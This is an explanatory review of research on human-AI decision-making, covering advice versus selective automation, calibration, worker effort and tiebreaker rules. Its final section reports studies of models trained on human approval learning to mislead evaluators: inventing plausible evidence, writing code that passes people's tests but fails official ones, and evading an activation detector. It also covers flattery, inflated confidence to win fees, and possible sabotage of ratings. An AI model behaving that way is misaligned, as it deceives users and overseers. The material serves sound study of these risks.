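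The second loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked at random.

Using a more accurate model gave people no clear advantage. GPT-4o was 16 points better than Llama 3 at choosing a course of action, but neither model's users differed detectably from the control group. Relevant conditions came up most often in conversations with Command R+, yet its users named the fewest. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics also had little relation to how well people did with each model.

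Simulated patients did not reproduce the problem either. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models, the results were better and less varied than with people, and only weakly correlated with theirs. This points to a risk for any developer who trains an adviser with a surrogate reader, because a simulated patient who reports every symptom clearly gives the adviser no reason to learn to ask about symptoms a real patient might leave out.

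All three models are old by the standards of late 2026. A newer model that asks better questions could reduce the first loss, though users would still have to choose well from its suggestions. Studies with newer models don't yet show whether the gap has narrowed. The leading models in Shu and colleagues' 2026 experiment withheld their verdicts, so people couldn't simply follow them. Cohen, Feng and colleagues also used newer models in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), but they chose the questions in their main comparisons so that the AI was right exactly 60% of the time. Their results are therefore little guide to how people use a current model at its normal accuracy.

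### When a better AI makes people work less

People may also stop checking advice that is usually right. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) models this as a choice about effort. In a simplified version, a worker gains 1 point for a right decision and loses 0.2 points for the effort of a careful check, which always finds the right answer. Checking therefore yields 0.8 points. If the AI is right 75% of the time, accepting its answer yields an average of 0.75 points, so the worker checks everything and is always right. If the AI is right 85% of the time, accepting its answer yields 0.85, so the worker stops checking and is right only 85% of the time.

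The better AI has lowered the accuracy of the decisions by 15 percentage points, but the worker is slightly better off because it has saved them effort. Whether this counts as a failure depends on who bears the cost of mistakes. An employer could pay more for right answers, but the necessary reward rises quickly. If V is the worker's reward for a right decision, C the cost of checking and a the AI's accuracy, checking is worthwhile when

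V > C / (1 − a)

If C is 0.2, the reward must exceed 1.33 points when the AI is 85% accurate, 4 points when it is 95% accurate and 20 points when it is 99% accurate. Gérard Cachon, who studies operations at the Wharton School, similarly says in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* that motivating people to inspect an AI's work becomes more expensive as the AI improves.

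Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. They judged from job applications whether each candidate's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so the candidates' real scores were known. Recruiters worked either without an AI or with one of three AIs, and those with an AI read in the instructions how accurate it was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, eight of them with the AI's help, and then judged 32 more without feedback. Each AI's figure in the table is the average for recruiters without an AI plus that AI's estimated effect.

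| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Nearly 100% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls it a "clear and striking" result that recruiters did better with the 75% AI than with the 85% one. But the difference was only one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The advantage was somewhat clearer on a ten-point scale that also gave credit for being confident when right, with averages of about 7.4 and 7.2 (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical adjustments). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the result would replicate. He also points out that, besides giving different percentages, the instructions said one AI had performed "well" and the other "very well", so the recruiters may have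 reacted to the wording.

The difference in time is much larger and unlikely to be chance. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI, while the weaker AI made recruiters work about 50% longer. So the experiment supports the prediction that people work harder with a less reliable adviser, but it doesn't show that a good adviser makes them work less than they would alone.

Lost effort can't explain most of the shortfall either. Collins observes that recruiters with the 85% AI would have done about ten points better if they had accepted everything it said. Those with the nearly perfect AI relied too much on their own judgement. They knew that it was right more than 99% of the time, yet they rejected about 15% of its recommendations, almost always wrongly.

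The results are mixed for a developer who trains for accuracy. Raising the AI's accuracy from 75% to 85% did not detectably improve the recruiters' decisions, but raising it from 85% to nearly 100% improved them by about ten points.

### Whether calibrated confidence helps

Showing people the AI's confidence, so that they can focus their checking on doubtful answers, has produced mixed results. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, summarize earlier experiments in which people followed advice more often when the AI's confidence was higher, but their final decisions didn't improve. In Vaccaro and colleagues' collection, neither displayed confidence nor explanations had a significant effect on how well people working with an AI did compared with the better of the person or the AI alone.

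Calibration may matter less than its defenders expect. Nalisnick and colleagues report that Cao and colleagues found people benefited from confidence scores whether or not the scores were calibrated. One explanation would be that people mostly use confidence to rank answers. An AI that shows 90% for its best answers and 70% for its worst can give the same ranking as one that shows 80% and 55%. Resolution would then matter more to users than calibration. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' study, participants did better with a less calibrated display.

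Cohen and colleagues compared several ways of supporting an AI's answer. In their first experiment, 27 people tried to find the missing pieces of visual patterns. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Seeing the answer hardly changed their confidence, but the explanation raised it without improving their accuracy.

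In two further experiments, each group of 20 people saw the AI's answer with a different kind of support. One experiment used visual puzzles and the other used logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was right on six of every ten questions.

| Task | Support added to the AI's answer | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
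|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Visual puzzles | AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Logic questions | None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic questions | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic questions | AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the visual puzzles, people without an AI were right 24.6% of the time, so every kind of advice helped greatly. The differences between kinds of support could have been due to chance. On the logic questions, the AI's explanations were clearly the best support. People who read them accepted more of the AI's right answers, corrected more of its wrong ones, and scored 12.5 points higher than the AI alone. Showing people probabilities helped no more than showing them only the answer.

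The difference between the tasks may arise because readers can follow a written argument step by step and notice a false one, but have more trouble comparing a verbal description of a visual pattern with the picture. Even with the best explanations, people missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

This experiment tested the form of the display more than the value of calibration. The researchers selected questions to fix the AI's accuracy at 60%, and probabilities that are calibrated over all questions may not be calibrated over the selected ones. A better test would keep the answers and the layout the same and change only whether the probabilities were calibrated.

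### Three explanations and the targets they favour

Better advice can fail to improve decisions because people misread it, misjudge their own ability, or stop trying. Each explanation gives developers a reason to train the adviser for something different.

**People misread the advice.** This explanation fits the radiologists best, and it favours training on the decisions people make. A developer who knows how users distort a probability can correct for it, and one who knows what users have already seen can give them new information. But the developer has to identify the particular mistake, because a display that makes up for underweighting will make double-counting worse. Developers can't tell the two apart from a single measurement of how far people move towards the AI. The researchers could tell them apart only because they had the same radiologists' opinions with and without the AI.

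**People misjudge themselves.** Someone who is right 60% of the time but thinks it is 80% will reject advice that is right 70% of the time, and lose ten percentage points of accuracy. An AI that exaggerated its confidence could persuade this person to take the advice, but it would also mislead users who know their own ability, as in the example with the 85% cutoff. Correcting the person's view of their own ability avoids that side effect, but it works only if the AI's stated confidence matches its accuracy, because the person has to compare that confidence with their own ability. This explanation therefore favours training for calibration.

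Ma and colleagues tested such a correction in three experiments. In the first, people predicted incomes alone, then saw the AI's answer and decided again. They made more mistakes when their confidence didn't match whether they were right. The second experiment tested three remedies without an AI. Asking people to think of reasons for the opposite answer improved the match, as did telling them how well calibrated they had been. Asking them to treat their answers as bets did not clearly help. People disliked arguing against themselves and found it tiring. In the third experiment, better-calibrated self-confidence led to better decisions with an AI. It reduced under-reliance but not over-reliance, possibly because people who have independently made the same mistake as the AI see no disagreement that would prompt them to reconsider.

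Martin's analysis suggests that self-knowledge matters for experts too. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from the AI. A gap one standard deviation smaller went with an extra gain of about half a percentage point, nearly as large as the average gain from the AI. But the evidence is fragile, because when Martin measured calibration with the ECE instead, the association was weaker and could have been chance (p = 0.24). The analysis also doesn't show that improving a radiologist's calibration would produce the gain.

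**People stop trying.** Dell'Acqua concludes that organizations may sometimes want a less accurate AI to keep people attentive. Under the same model, showing workers how likely the AI is to be right in each case may work better. Suppose the 85% AI is right on 95% of half the cases and 75% of the other half, and shows the relevant figure with each case. A worker who gives up 0.2 points to check a case will accept the AI's answers in the first half and check those in the second. The decisions are then right (95 + 100)/2 = 97.5% of the time.

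| What the worker has | Cases checked | Final accuracy | Value to the worker, after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% AI, same confidence on every case | All | 100% | 0.80 |
| 85% AI, same confidence on every case | None | 85% | 0.85 |
| 85% AI, shows 95% or 75% | Half | 97.5% | 0.875 |
| 99% AI, same confidence on every case | None | 99% | 0.99 |

With the more informative display, the worker is nearly as accurate as with the weak AI and puts in half the effort. If the developer instead raised the 75% display to 85%, the worker would stop checking and accuracy would fall back to 85%. This loss of effort is a reason to train for calibration and resolution while the AI still makes many mistakes. Once the AI is right 99% of the time, accepting its answers without checking leads to more accurate decisions than checking half of the cases did with the weaker model, though a check may still be justified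 when a mistake could kill someone.

None of this would have helped most of the people in Bean and colleagues' study who left out symptoms, because their problem began before they had any advice to misread. To fix it, a developer has to score whole conversations, as Wu and colleagues did, and use simulated patients who forget things.

### Whether training can fix the user

A developer who favours accuracy can reply that people use AI badly in these experiments because they have had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked how much practice participants received in the 74 papers from Vaccaro and colleagues' review. In a typical experiment, participants answered about 30 questions in one session, had no practice and were never told the right answers. Only ten of the papers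 included groups that received this feedback.

Those groups tended to do better. The table compares people who had an AI with either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better, again using Hedges' g.

| What people received | Average effect (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
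| Explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The contrast is strongest for explanations. Without feedback, people may accept a wrong answer because its explanation is convincing. With feedback, they can learn which explanations to trust. But the last row rests on only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. The studies with feedback may also have differed from the others in other ways. None of the 74 papers reported an experiment that randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so Berger and colleagues call for such experiments.

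Other evidence also supports the reply. Ma and colleagues improved decisions without changing the AI, and explanations on Cohen and colleagues' logic questions made people more accurate than the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that many more patients would be best served by a radiologist working with an AI if radiologists correctly combined its predictions with their own judgment. Cachon suggests teaching people to recognize which tasks an AI does well. For example, a radiologist might learn that the AI is reliable on one lung condition and poor on another, which is easier than learning to judge each prediction.

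How well people can learn to recognize an AI's mistakes depends on the job. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment had eight practice rounds with feedback and an AI, but an 85% accurate AI makes only about one mistake in eight answers, so they had little chance to learn what its mistakes looked like. Radiologists often can't learn from outcomes, because no test will show whether their reading was right. A hospital could train them on cases that specialists have already reviewed, but it would have to recheck the training whenever an update changed the AI's mistakes.

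Berger and colleagues examined three studies that had recorded every answer and found that participants learned to follow a better AI only when informative signals were available. An AI trained for accuracy alone may give no sign of which answers are wrong. In that case, feedback can teach people how often to trust it but not when. For user training to be worthwhile, the developer may also have to train the AI so that its confidence or explanations differ between right and wrong answers.

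## When to advise, automate or combine judgements

Training an adviser to suit its users, like training the users, assumes that a person should decide every case after seeing the AI's advice. But with selective automation, the AI could decide the cases where it is confident and pass the rest to a person. Or the person could commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, and a rule could combine the two. If either arrangement leads to better decisions than advice does, a developer would do better to build that than to improve the adviser.

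### Comparing the advised person with the AI

A developer can choose between advice and automation without knowing why people misuse advice, as Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) show in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Their method needs a calibrated model and one measured curve. Let x be the model's probability that the answer is yes, and let V(x) be the chance that a person who sees x decides correctly. An AI deciding alone would answer yes when x is above 50% and no when it is below, so it would be right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The best policy is to automate a case when

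max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and otherwise to show x to a person. Laziness, overconfidence and private knowledge all affect V(x), so the developer doesn't have to measure them separately.

Suppose an AI gives the probability that a claim is true, and people who see that number are right as often as the last column shows.

| AI's probability | Share of claims | AI alone is right | Advised person is right |
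|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 90% | 80% |
| 40% | 20% | 60% | 66% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% | 68% |
| 95% | 30% | 95% | 90% |

Across all the claims, the AI alone is right 79.5% of the time, and advised people are right 77.8% of the time. If the AI decides the claims in the top and bottom rows and advised people decide those in the middle two, accuracy rises to 82.3%.

Automation can beat advice only when people use advice imperfectly, since an ideal user could always copy the AI. In the model of Amin and colleagues, the doctor double-counts evidence shared with the AI. If the overlap is moderate, the AI should take over only when it is more accurate than the doctor by some margin, but if the overlap is severe, it should take over as soon as it is more accurate at all.

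The curve also shows whether people would do better with less information. Suppose the developer displays 50% for both middle rows, which is still calibrated because half of those claims are true. If people who see 50% are right 62% of the time, pooling the two rows lowers their accuracy there from 67% to 62%. But if seeing 50% makes people work much harder, they might be right 72% of the time, and pooling would help. Showing exact probabilities is generally best when V is convex, meaning that the curve never rises above a straight line between two of its points. Where it does rise above such a line, pooling can help. This could happen because people respond least to the most confident predictions, or because the predictions discourage effort.

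In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) propose this kind of pooling as a way to improve decisions without deceiving anyone. In their setting, the person knows nothing that the AI doesn't, and a two-level signal works better than the exact probability. But as Agarwal and colleagues point out, automating the decision would work even better in that setting, so pooling is useful there only if a person has to decide.

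The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on which cases the developer has grouped under it. This assumption fails when the person and the AI share evidence. Suppose they know exactly the same things. If the person sees 50% for a truly uncertain claim, they can only guess. But if the developer shows 50% for a mixture of certain truths and certain falsehoods, the person gets every claim right because they already know which are which. The method is therefore riskier for radiologists who read the same X-ray as the AI.

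### Fact-checking with and without automation

Agarwal and colleagues measured V by asking 1,501 people in the United States to judge 30 statements each. The statements were based on material from Wikipedia. Participants could search the web, earned more for accurate answers, and saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, which had no web access. They were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, but the two did well on different statements. When the AI gave 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better by copying it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave 50%.

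This drop in effort was too small to justify hiding predictions, since the data were consistent with a convex V. The researchers used the curve to predict how several arrangements would perform, then tested them on 2,000 new participants. In the table, statements decided by the AI take no human time.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
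| AI alone | – | 73.3% | 0 |
| People alone | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |
| People see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
| People see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest alone | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |
| AI decides when confident, people see its probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |

Selective automation beat both the AI alone and people with advice, and it cut human time by more than half. But showing people the AI's probability on the statements left to them added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. A probability near 50% gives people little information. Combining people's stated probabilities with the AI's would also have added little. A formula fitted to do this reached 75.3%.

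Automation also changes the mix of cases that people receive. If the AI judged only the statements it rated more than 58% likely to be true, the rest would be false more often than usual. Agarwal and colleagues predict that people who knew this and adjusted would be right on 65.3% of the remaining statements, compared with 61.2% if they judged them as before.

Advised people lost accuracy mainly because they trusted their own information too much. The researchers estimate that correcting this would have added 1.7 points, while correcting their underuse of the AI's probability would have added 0.1. In the radiology experiment, people had the opposite problem. A developer might exaggerate the AI's confidence to address both problems, expecting accuracy to rise to 74.7% if people kept taking the numbers at face value. But once people learned what the numbers really meant, the researchers calculate,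 accuracy would be 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% with honest numbers, because the exaggerated display merges predictions that are more useful when kept separate.

The August 2026 revision of the paper repeats the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, which was right 86.4% of the time with web access. The best policy would pass 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. This would add only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4o, because people would be only slightly better than Sol on most of those statements. The researchers assumed that people would respond to a probability from Sol as they did to one from GPT-4o. The calculation probably understates Sol's accuracy, because when the researchers re-examined 20 of its supposed errors, 12 involved a wrong or ambiguous reference answer.

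### Passing doubtful cases to people at Google DeepMind

AI developers face the same choice when they check their own models' output. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI rater with people recruited online, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The AI rater searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common rating, and its confidence was the share of valid ratings that matched the verdict. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote of several people.

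The AI's confidence was 62% or less on 280 sentences. It was right on only 60.5% of these, while people's majority vote was right on 71.3%, so passing these sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

They then tried nine kinds of help for the people who rated the doubtful sentences. With the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict, individual accuracy was 86% when the verdict was right, up from 71.3% without help, but people became significantly less accurate when the verdict was wrong. Showing only the search results and the quotations the AI had selected worked better, because people could use the evidence without adopting the AI's conclusion. Accuracy was then 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without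 help, a difference that could be chance.

With this help and a majority vote, the whole system reached 91.3% accuracy. Some of the extra two points may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences. By then, the evidence no longer improved accuracy on the doubtful sentences, and the full display with verdict and confidence reduced it. Jain and colleagues conclude that a developer has to keep adapting the help as people improve.

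### What the router can't know

A router, the rule that decides who gets each case, can use only what the system records. Nalisnick and colleagues study a router that compares the AI's confidence with an estimate of the person's chance of being right. They prove that, given calibrated estimates, it makes the best possible choices if and only if it groups cases finely enough to separate those where the person is better from those where the AI is better, so the person's average accuracy isn't enough. As the person's expertise becomes more detailed, the groups may have to become finer, until the router captures so much of what the person knows that the person may no longer be necessary.

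If the person has information that the system lacks, the router may never be able to tell which cases the person should decide. Suppose an AI is right on 70% of a group of scans that look alike to the system. The doctor has met the patients and noticed something about 40% of them, and is right about those patients 95% of the time. The doctor is right about the others 50% of the time, for an average of 68%, so the router gives every scan to the AI and accuracy is 70%. A router that knew which patients the doctor had noticed something about would reach 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%, but further training on the scans can't provide that information.

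One remedy is to let the person choose when to delegate and when to take advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 expert players teamed up with 16 AI agents for 24 question-answering matches. Players could let an agent answer without seeing its answer first, or look at its suggestion and decide what to do with it. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. Players missed 3.9% of their opportunities to use a correct suggestion, and over-relied on misleading ones 1.7% of the time. People who overrate their own knowledge, like the fact-checkers, might choose less well than these experts.

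Another remedy is to ask the person for a judgement on every case and combine it with the AI's. If the doctor reports a diagnosis and whether they are sure of it, a rule that follows the diagnosis only when the doctor is sure also reaches 80%. Nalisnick and colleagues consider combination the more natural choice when the person knows a lot that the system doesn't. But the doctor then has to read every scan, so combining judgements doesn't save labour as automation would.

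Combining judgements can also count the same evidence twice. One standard formula adjusts the AI's probabilities according to how often the person gives each answer when it is right and when it is wrong. This assumes that the person and the AI make mistakes independently. In tests where both judged the same everyday photographs, the best-calibrated version of the AI never gave the best combined predictions. Nalisnick and colleagues then simulated a person who knew only a patient's age and sex and the location of a skin lesion, while the AI had only the image. With this separate evidence, the best-calibrated version did give the best combined predictions.

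### Independent judgements and a tiebreaker

A simpler rule needs no formula or past data. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) have a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person judges the case and breaks the tie.

The researchers simulated this rule with ten existing datasets, which held more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. The researchers combined the recorded answers of people who worked without AI, and compared the results with those of people who received advice. The tiebreaker rule was more accurate than the advised people on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.45 points.

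When the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, advised people switched to its answer only 34% of the time. Tiebreakers, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. Tiebreakers were worse at catching the AI's errors, rejecting 47% of them compared with 80% for advised people. But the AI was right 77% of the time, so they gained more than they lost by siding with it more often.

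Berger and colleagues also work out when advice should win. Let h be each person's accuracy and a the AI's, and suppose that everyone makes mistakes independently. The tiebreaker rule is right when at least two of the three are right, which has probability

ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah

An advised person who starts with the wrong answer accepts right advice with probability R, and one who starts with the right answer accepts wrong advice with probability W. Their final accuracy is

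ha + h(1 − a)(1 − W) + (1 − h)aR

If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the tiebreaker rule is right 82.6% of the time. People who respond to advice as they did in the ten datasets, accepting 34% of right advice (R) and 20% of wrong advice (W), would be right only 75.4% of the time. But if they accepted 90% of right advice and half of wrong advice, they would be right 84.6% of the time, more often than the tiebreaker rule.

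Advice can also beat the rule when people are poor at the task, because the tiebreaker is then poor too. Berger and colleagues compared their rule with 16 kinds of advice that came with explanations. The rule was better in 11 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. All three losses were in detecting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so the best choice there was to accept the AI's answer every time.

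The tiebreaker rule overrules the AI only when two people agree against it. If each person is right 70% of the time and they judge independently, they are right 84% of the time when they agree. The rule therefore improves on the AI alone only if the AI is less than 84% accurate.

The rule also had an advantage in the comparison with advice, because it brought in a second person as tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, while advised people never got a second opinion. People did better under the rule than with advice if the tiebreaker was of middling or high ability, but worse if the tiebreaker came from the weakest third. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled people for this role.

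Breast screening already uses a similar procedure, in which two people read each scan and others arbitrate. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimates that replacing the second reader with an AI would reduce readings before arbitration by 46.4%, increase arbitration readings by 60.3% and cut total reading time by 32.1%. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers arbitrated cases from a sample of 50,000 women. Screening with the AI was no worse than with two human readers, within a margin of 5%. The arbitrators corrected false alarms from the AI, but they also overruled it on some women whose cancers were found only later.

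### What each arrangement requires of the model

If the AI decides every case, the developer should train it for accuracy, giving more weight to more harmful mistakes. Selective automation also requires calibration. If DeepMind's rater had assigned 80% confidence to the 280 doubtful sentences, it would have been just as accurate, but the router would have left those sentences to the AI and the gain from involving people would have disappeared. Selective automation requires resolution too, because a router can't choose between cases that all have the same confidence.

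The tiebreaker rule ignores confidence, so the AI needs to be accurate, especially on the cases that people get wrong. A model that has learned to agree with its users would be a poor choice because it would repeat their mistakes. The AI needs to be well calibrated for rules that combine probabilities, which work best when its evidence differs from the person's.

Training on people's decisions makes sense when a person sees the AI's output and then decides, but the developer should measure those decisions on the cases that will reach people. In the fact-checking experiment, people used advice worst when the AI was confident, but under the best policy they would never see those cases. If DeepMind trained an adviser on all its sentences, the adviser might learn to show persuasive verdicts. These would do harm where the AI is unsure, because about 40% of its verdicts there are wrong.

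### When a person has to decide

A hospital or a court may need a person to make the decision even where automation would be more accurate. Berger and colleagues note that the law can hold a human expert responsible but not an algorithm, and that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-stakes uses. Jain and colleagues add that human values change, so people have to keep confirming what they want, and that a sufficiently capable AI might sabotage its own ratings.

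In the fact-checking results, having a person decide every case lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 72.3%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the predicted drop is larger, from 86.7% to 83.0%. If the loss does grow as AI improves, organizations that must have a person decide have more to gain from an adviser that people use well. The case for training on people's decisions is strongest for these organizations.

Liability can also change which advice is best. In *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, Yang (2025) studies an advice provider that shares the cost of mistakes with the person who makes the final decision, who can pay to review a case more closely. Because starting a review is costly, the provider does best by designing its advice around the points at which the person would start or stop reviewing, even if this blurs other distinctions between cases.

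Selective automation is hard to reconcile with a requirement that a person make every decision. The tiebreaker rule comes closer to meeting it, because at least one person reaches each final answer without the AI's influence. That person can explain the decision from their own reading of the case, whereas someone who merely accepted the AI's advice may not be able to.

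## Gaming and honesty when the human response is the target

An organization that must leave decisions to people has the most to gain from an adviser trained on how people respond. But a model trained this way can raise its score by misleading people as well as by helping them. Whether it learns to mislead or to help depends on which response the developer rewards.

### Approval, agreement and correctness

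Suppose someone asks an AI whether to buy a certain used car. The developer could reward the AI when the person likes the answer (approval), follows it (agreement), or makes a decision that turns out to be right (correctness). If the AI talks the person into buying a bad car, it probably earns the rewards for approval and agreement, but certainly not the one for correctness. If the person recognizes that the advice is bad and doesn't buy the car, the AI earns only the correctness reward.

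Suppose an adviser is right 70% of the time, and a more forceful style raises the share of its advice that people accept from 60% to 90%, whether or not the advice is right. A reward for agreement always favours the forceful style. If people are right 80% of the time alone, that style lowers their accuracy from 74% to 71%, so a reward for correct decisions discourages it. But if they are right only 50% of the time alone, the forceful style raises their accuracy from 62% to 68%, and a reward for correct decisions favours it too. Rewarding correct decisions can therefore still teach a model to persuade, but only where its advice is better than the person's own judgement.

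A business can reward agreement without meaning to, because it earns money when people use its product. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models this incentive. For each task, a user can do the work herself, which always succeeds, or pay an AI that may fail a fee worth less than her effort. If success is worth 10, her effort is worth 4 and the fee is 1, she gets 6 by doing the task and 10p − 1 on average by delegating it, where p is the AI's chance of success. She should delegate only when p is at least 70%. An AI that cares only about fees gains by signalling high confidence even on a task it has a 50% chance of completing. If she then delegates, she gets 4 on average instead of 6. Repeating the game might restrain the AI, because the user can see what happened before.

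A reward for agreement could teach an AI adviser to flatter. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had language models argue for assigned answers, some of them false, to reasoning questions. Of the tactics the researchers identified in the conversations, flattering the listener was most associated with success.

### What models learn from approval

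Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this procedure makes a model more correct or only more convincing.

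They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. For the reading task, the researchers tried two rewards, one that imitated people's verdicts on such arguments and one learned from users' general preferences between chatbots. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Those evaluators had run an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

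The researchers then had people judge 250 answers from each model, without knowing which model had written them. The 35 readers had three minutes per answer, the ten programmers had ten minutes, and both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The table's last two columns cover only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Mistaken verdicts, before | Mistaken verdicts, after | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
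|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitated verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' own correctness hardly improved. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the training, and the programmers spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after it, so the evaluators weren't getting careless.

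The models had learned to make errors harder to find. On the reading task, the trained model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. On the programming task, it wrote hard-to-read code that passed the kind of tests people write. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. A detector that reads a model's internal activity had recognized faulty programs almost perfectly when they came from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on these models, so a developer can't count on catching the problem after training.

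The models were small, and the evaluators were short of time, as many real users are. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether experts with unlimited time would have been fooled. But the training wasn't designed to produce deception, which makes the result more worrying than earlier demonstrations in which researchers instructed or trained models to deceive.

Approval can also be a poor measure of how advice affects decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants judged language models to be more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human advisers. The more an adviser agreed with them, the less manipulative they rated that adviser. But their final decisions about a donation were no different whether they received AI advice, human advice or no advice, so a developer who trained on those ratings would have been optimizing for something other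 than better decisions.

### Ratings given after the outcome

A person who rates advice as soon as they receive it has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself shapes that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), propose collecting the rating after the person has seen a consequence. A language model simulates that consequence, so people don't have to act on bad advice to train the adviser.

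Suppose a product has a 30% chance of suiting a shopper. It is worth 1 if it suits them and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. An honest adviser leaves the shopper believing the chance is 30%, so they expect 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 from buying and decline. A misleading adviser raises the shopper's estimate to 90%. The shopper now expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, buys the product and gives the adviser a high rating. If advisers are scored in hindsight on the value of the shopper's decision, the honest adviser scores higher, with 0 against an average of −0.4 for the misleading one.

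The misleading adviser gains nothing from its false claim because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the adviser said. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation comes from the adviser's own flawed picture of the world. But if the simulation wrongly gave the product a 60% chance of suiting the shopper, a purchase would appear to be worth 0.2, and the adviser would be rewarded for talking the shopper into it.

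The researchers trained small language models as shopping assistants, using a larger model to simulate the customer, the judge and the world. When the assistants were trained on immediate ratings, their ratings rose but the real value of the customers' choices fell. The researchers then tested two trained assistants on 200 people, each with a requirement to meet, such as a screen with 8K resolution. A choice was worth −1 if it failed the requirement, 0 if the person bought nothing, and otherwise up to 1, depending on how close the price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

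| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People advised by the first assistant would have done better, on average, to buy nothing, yet their first ratings slightly favoured that assistant.

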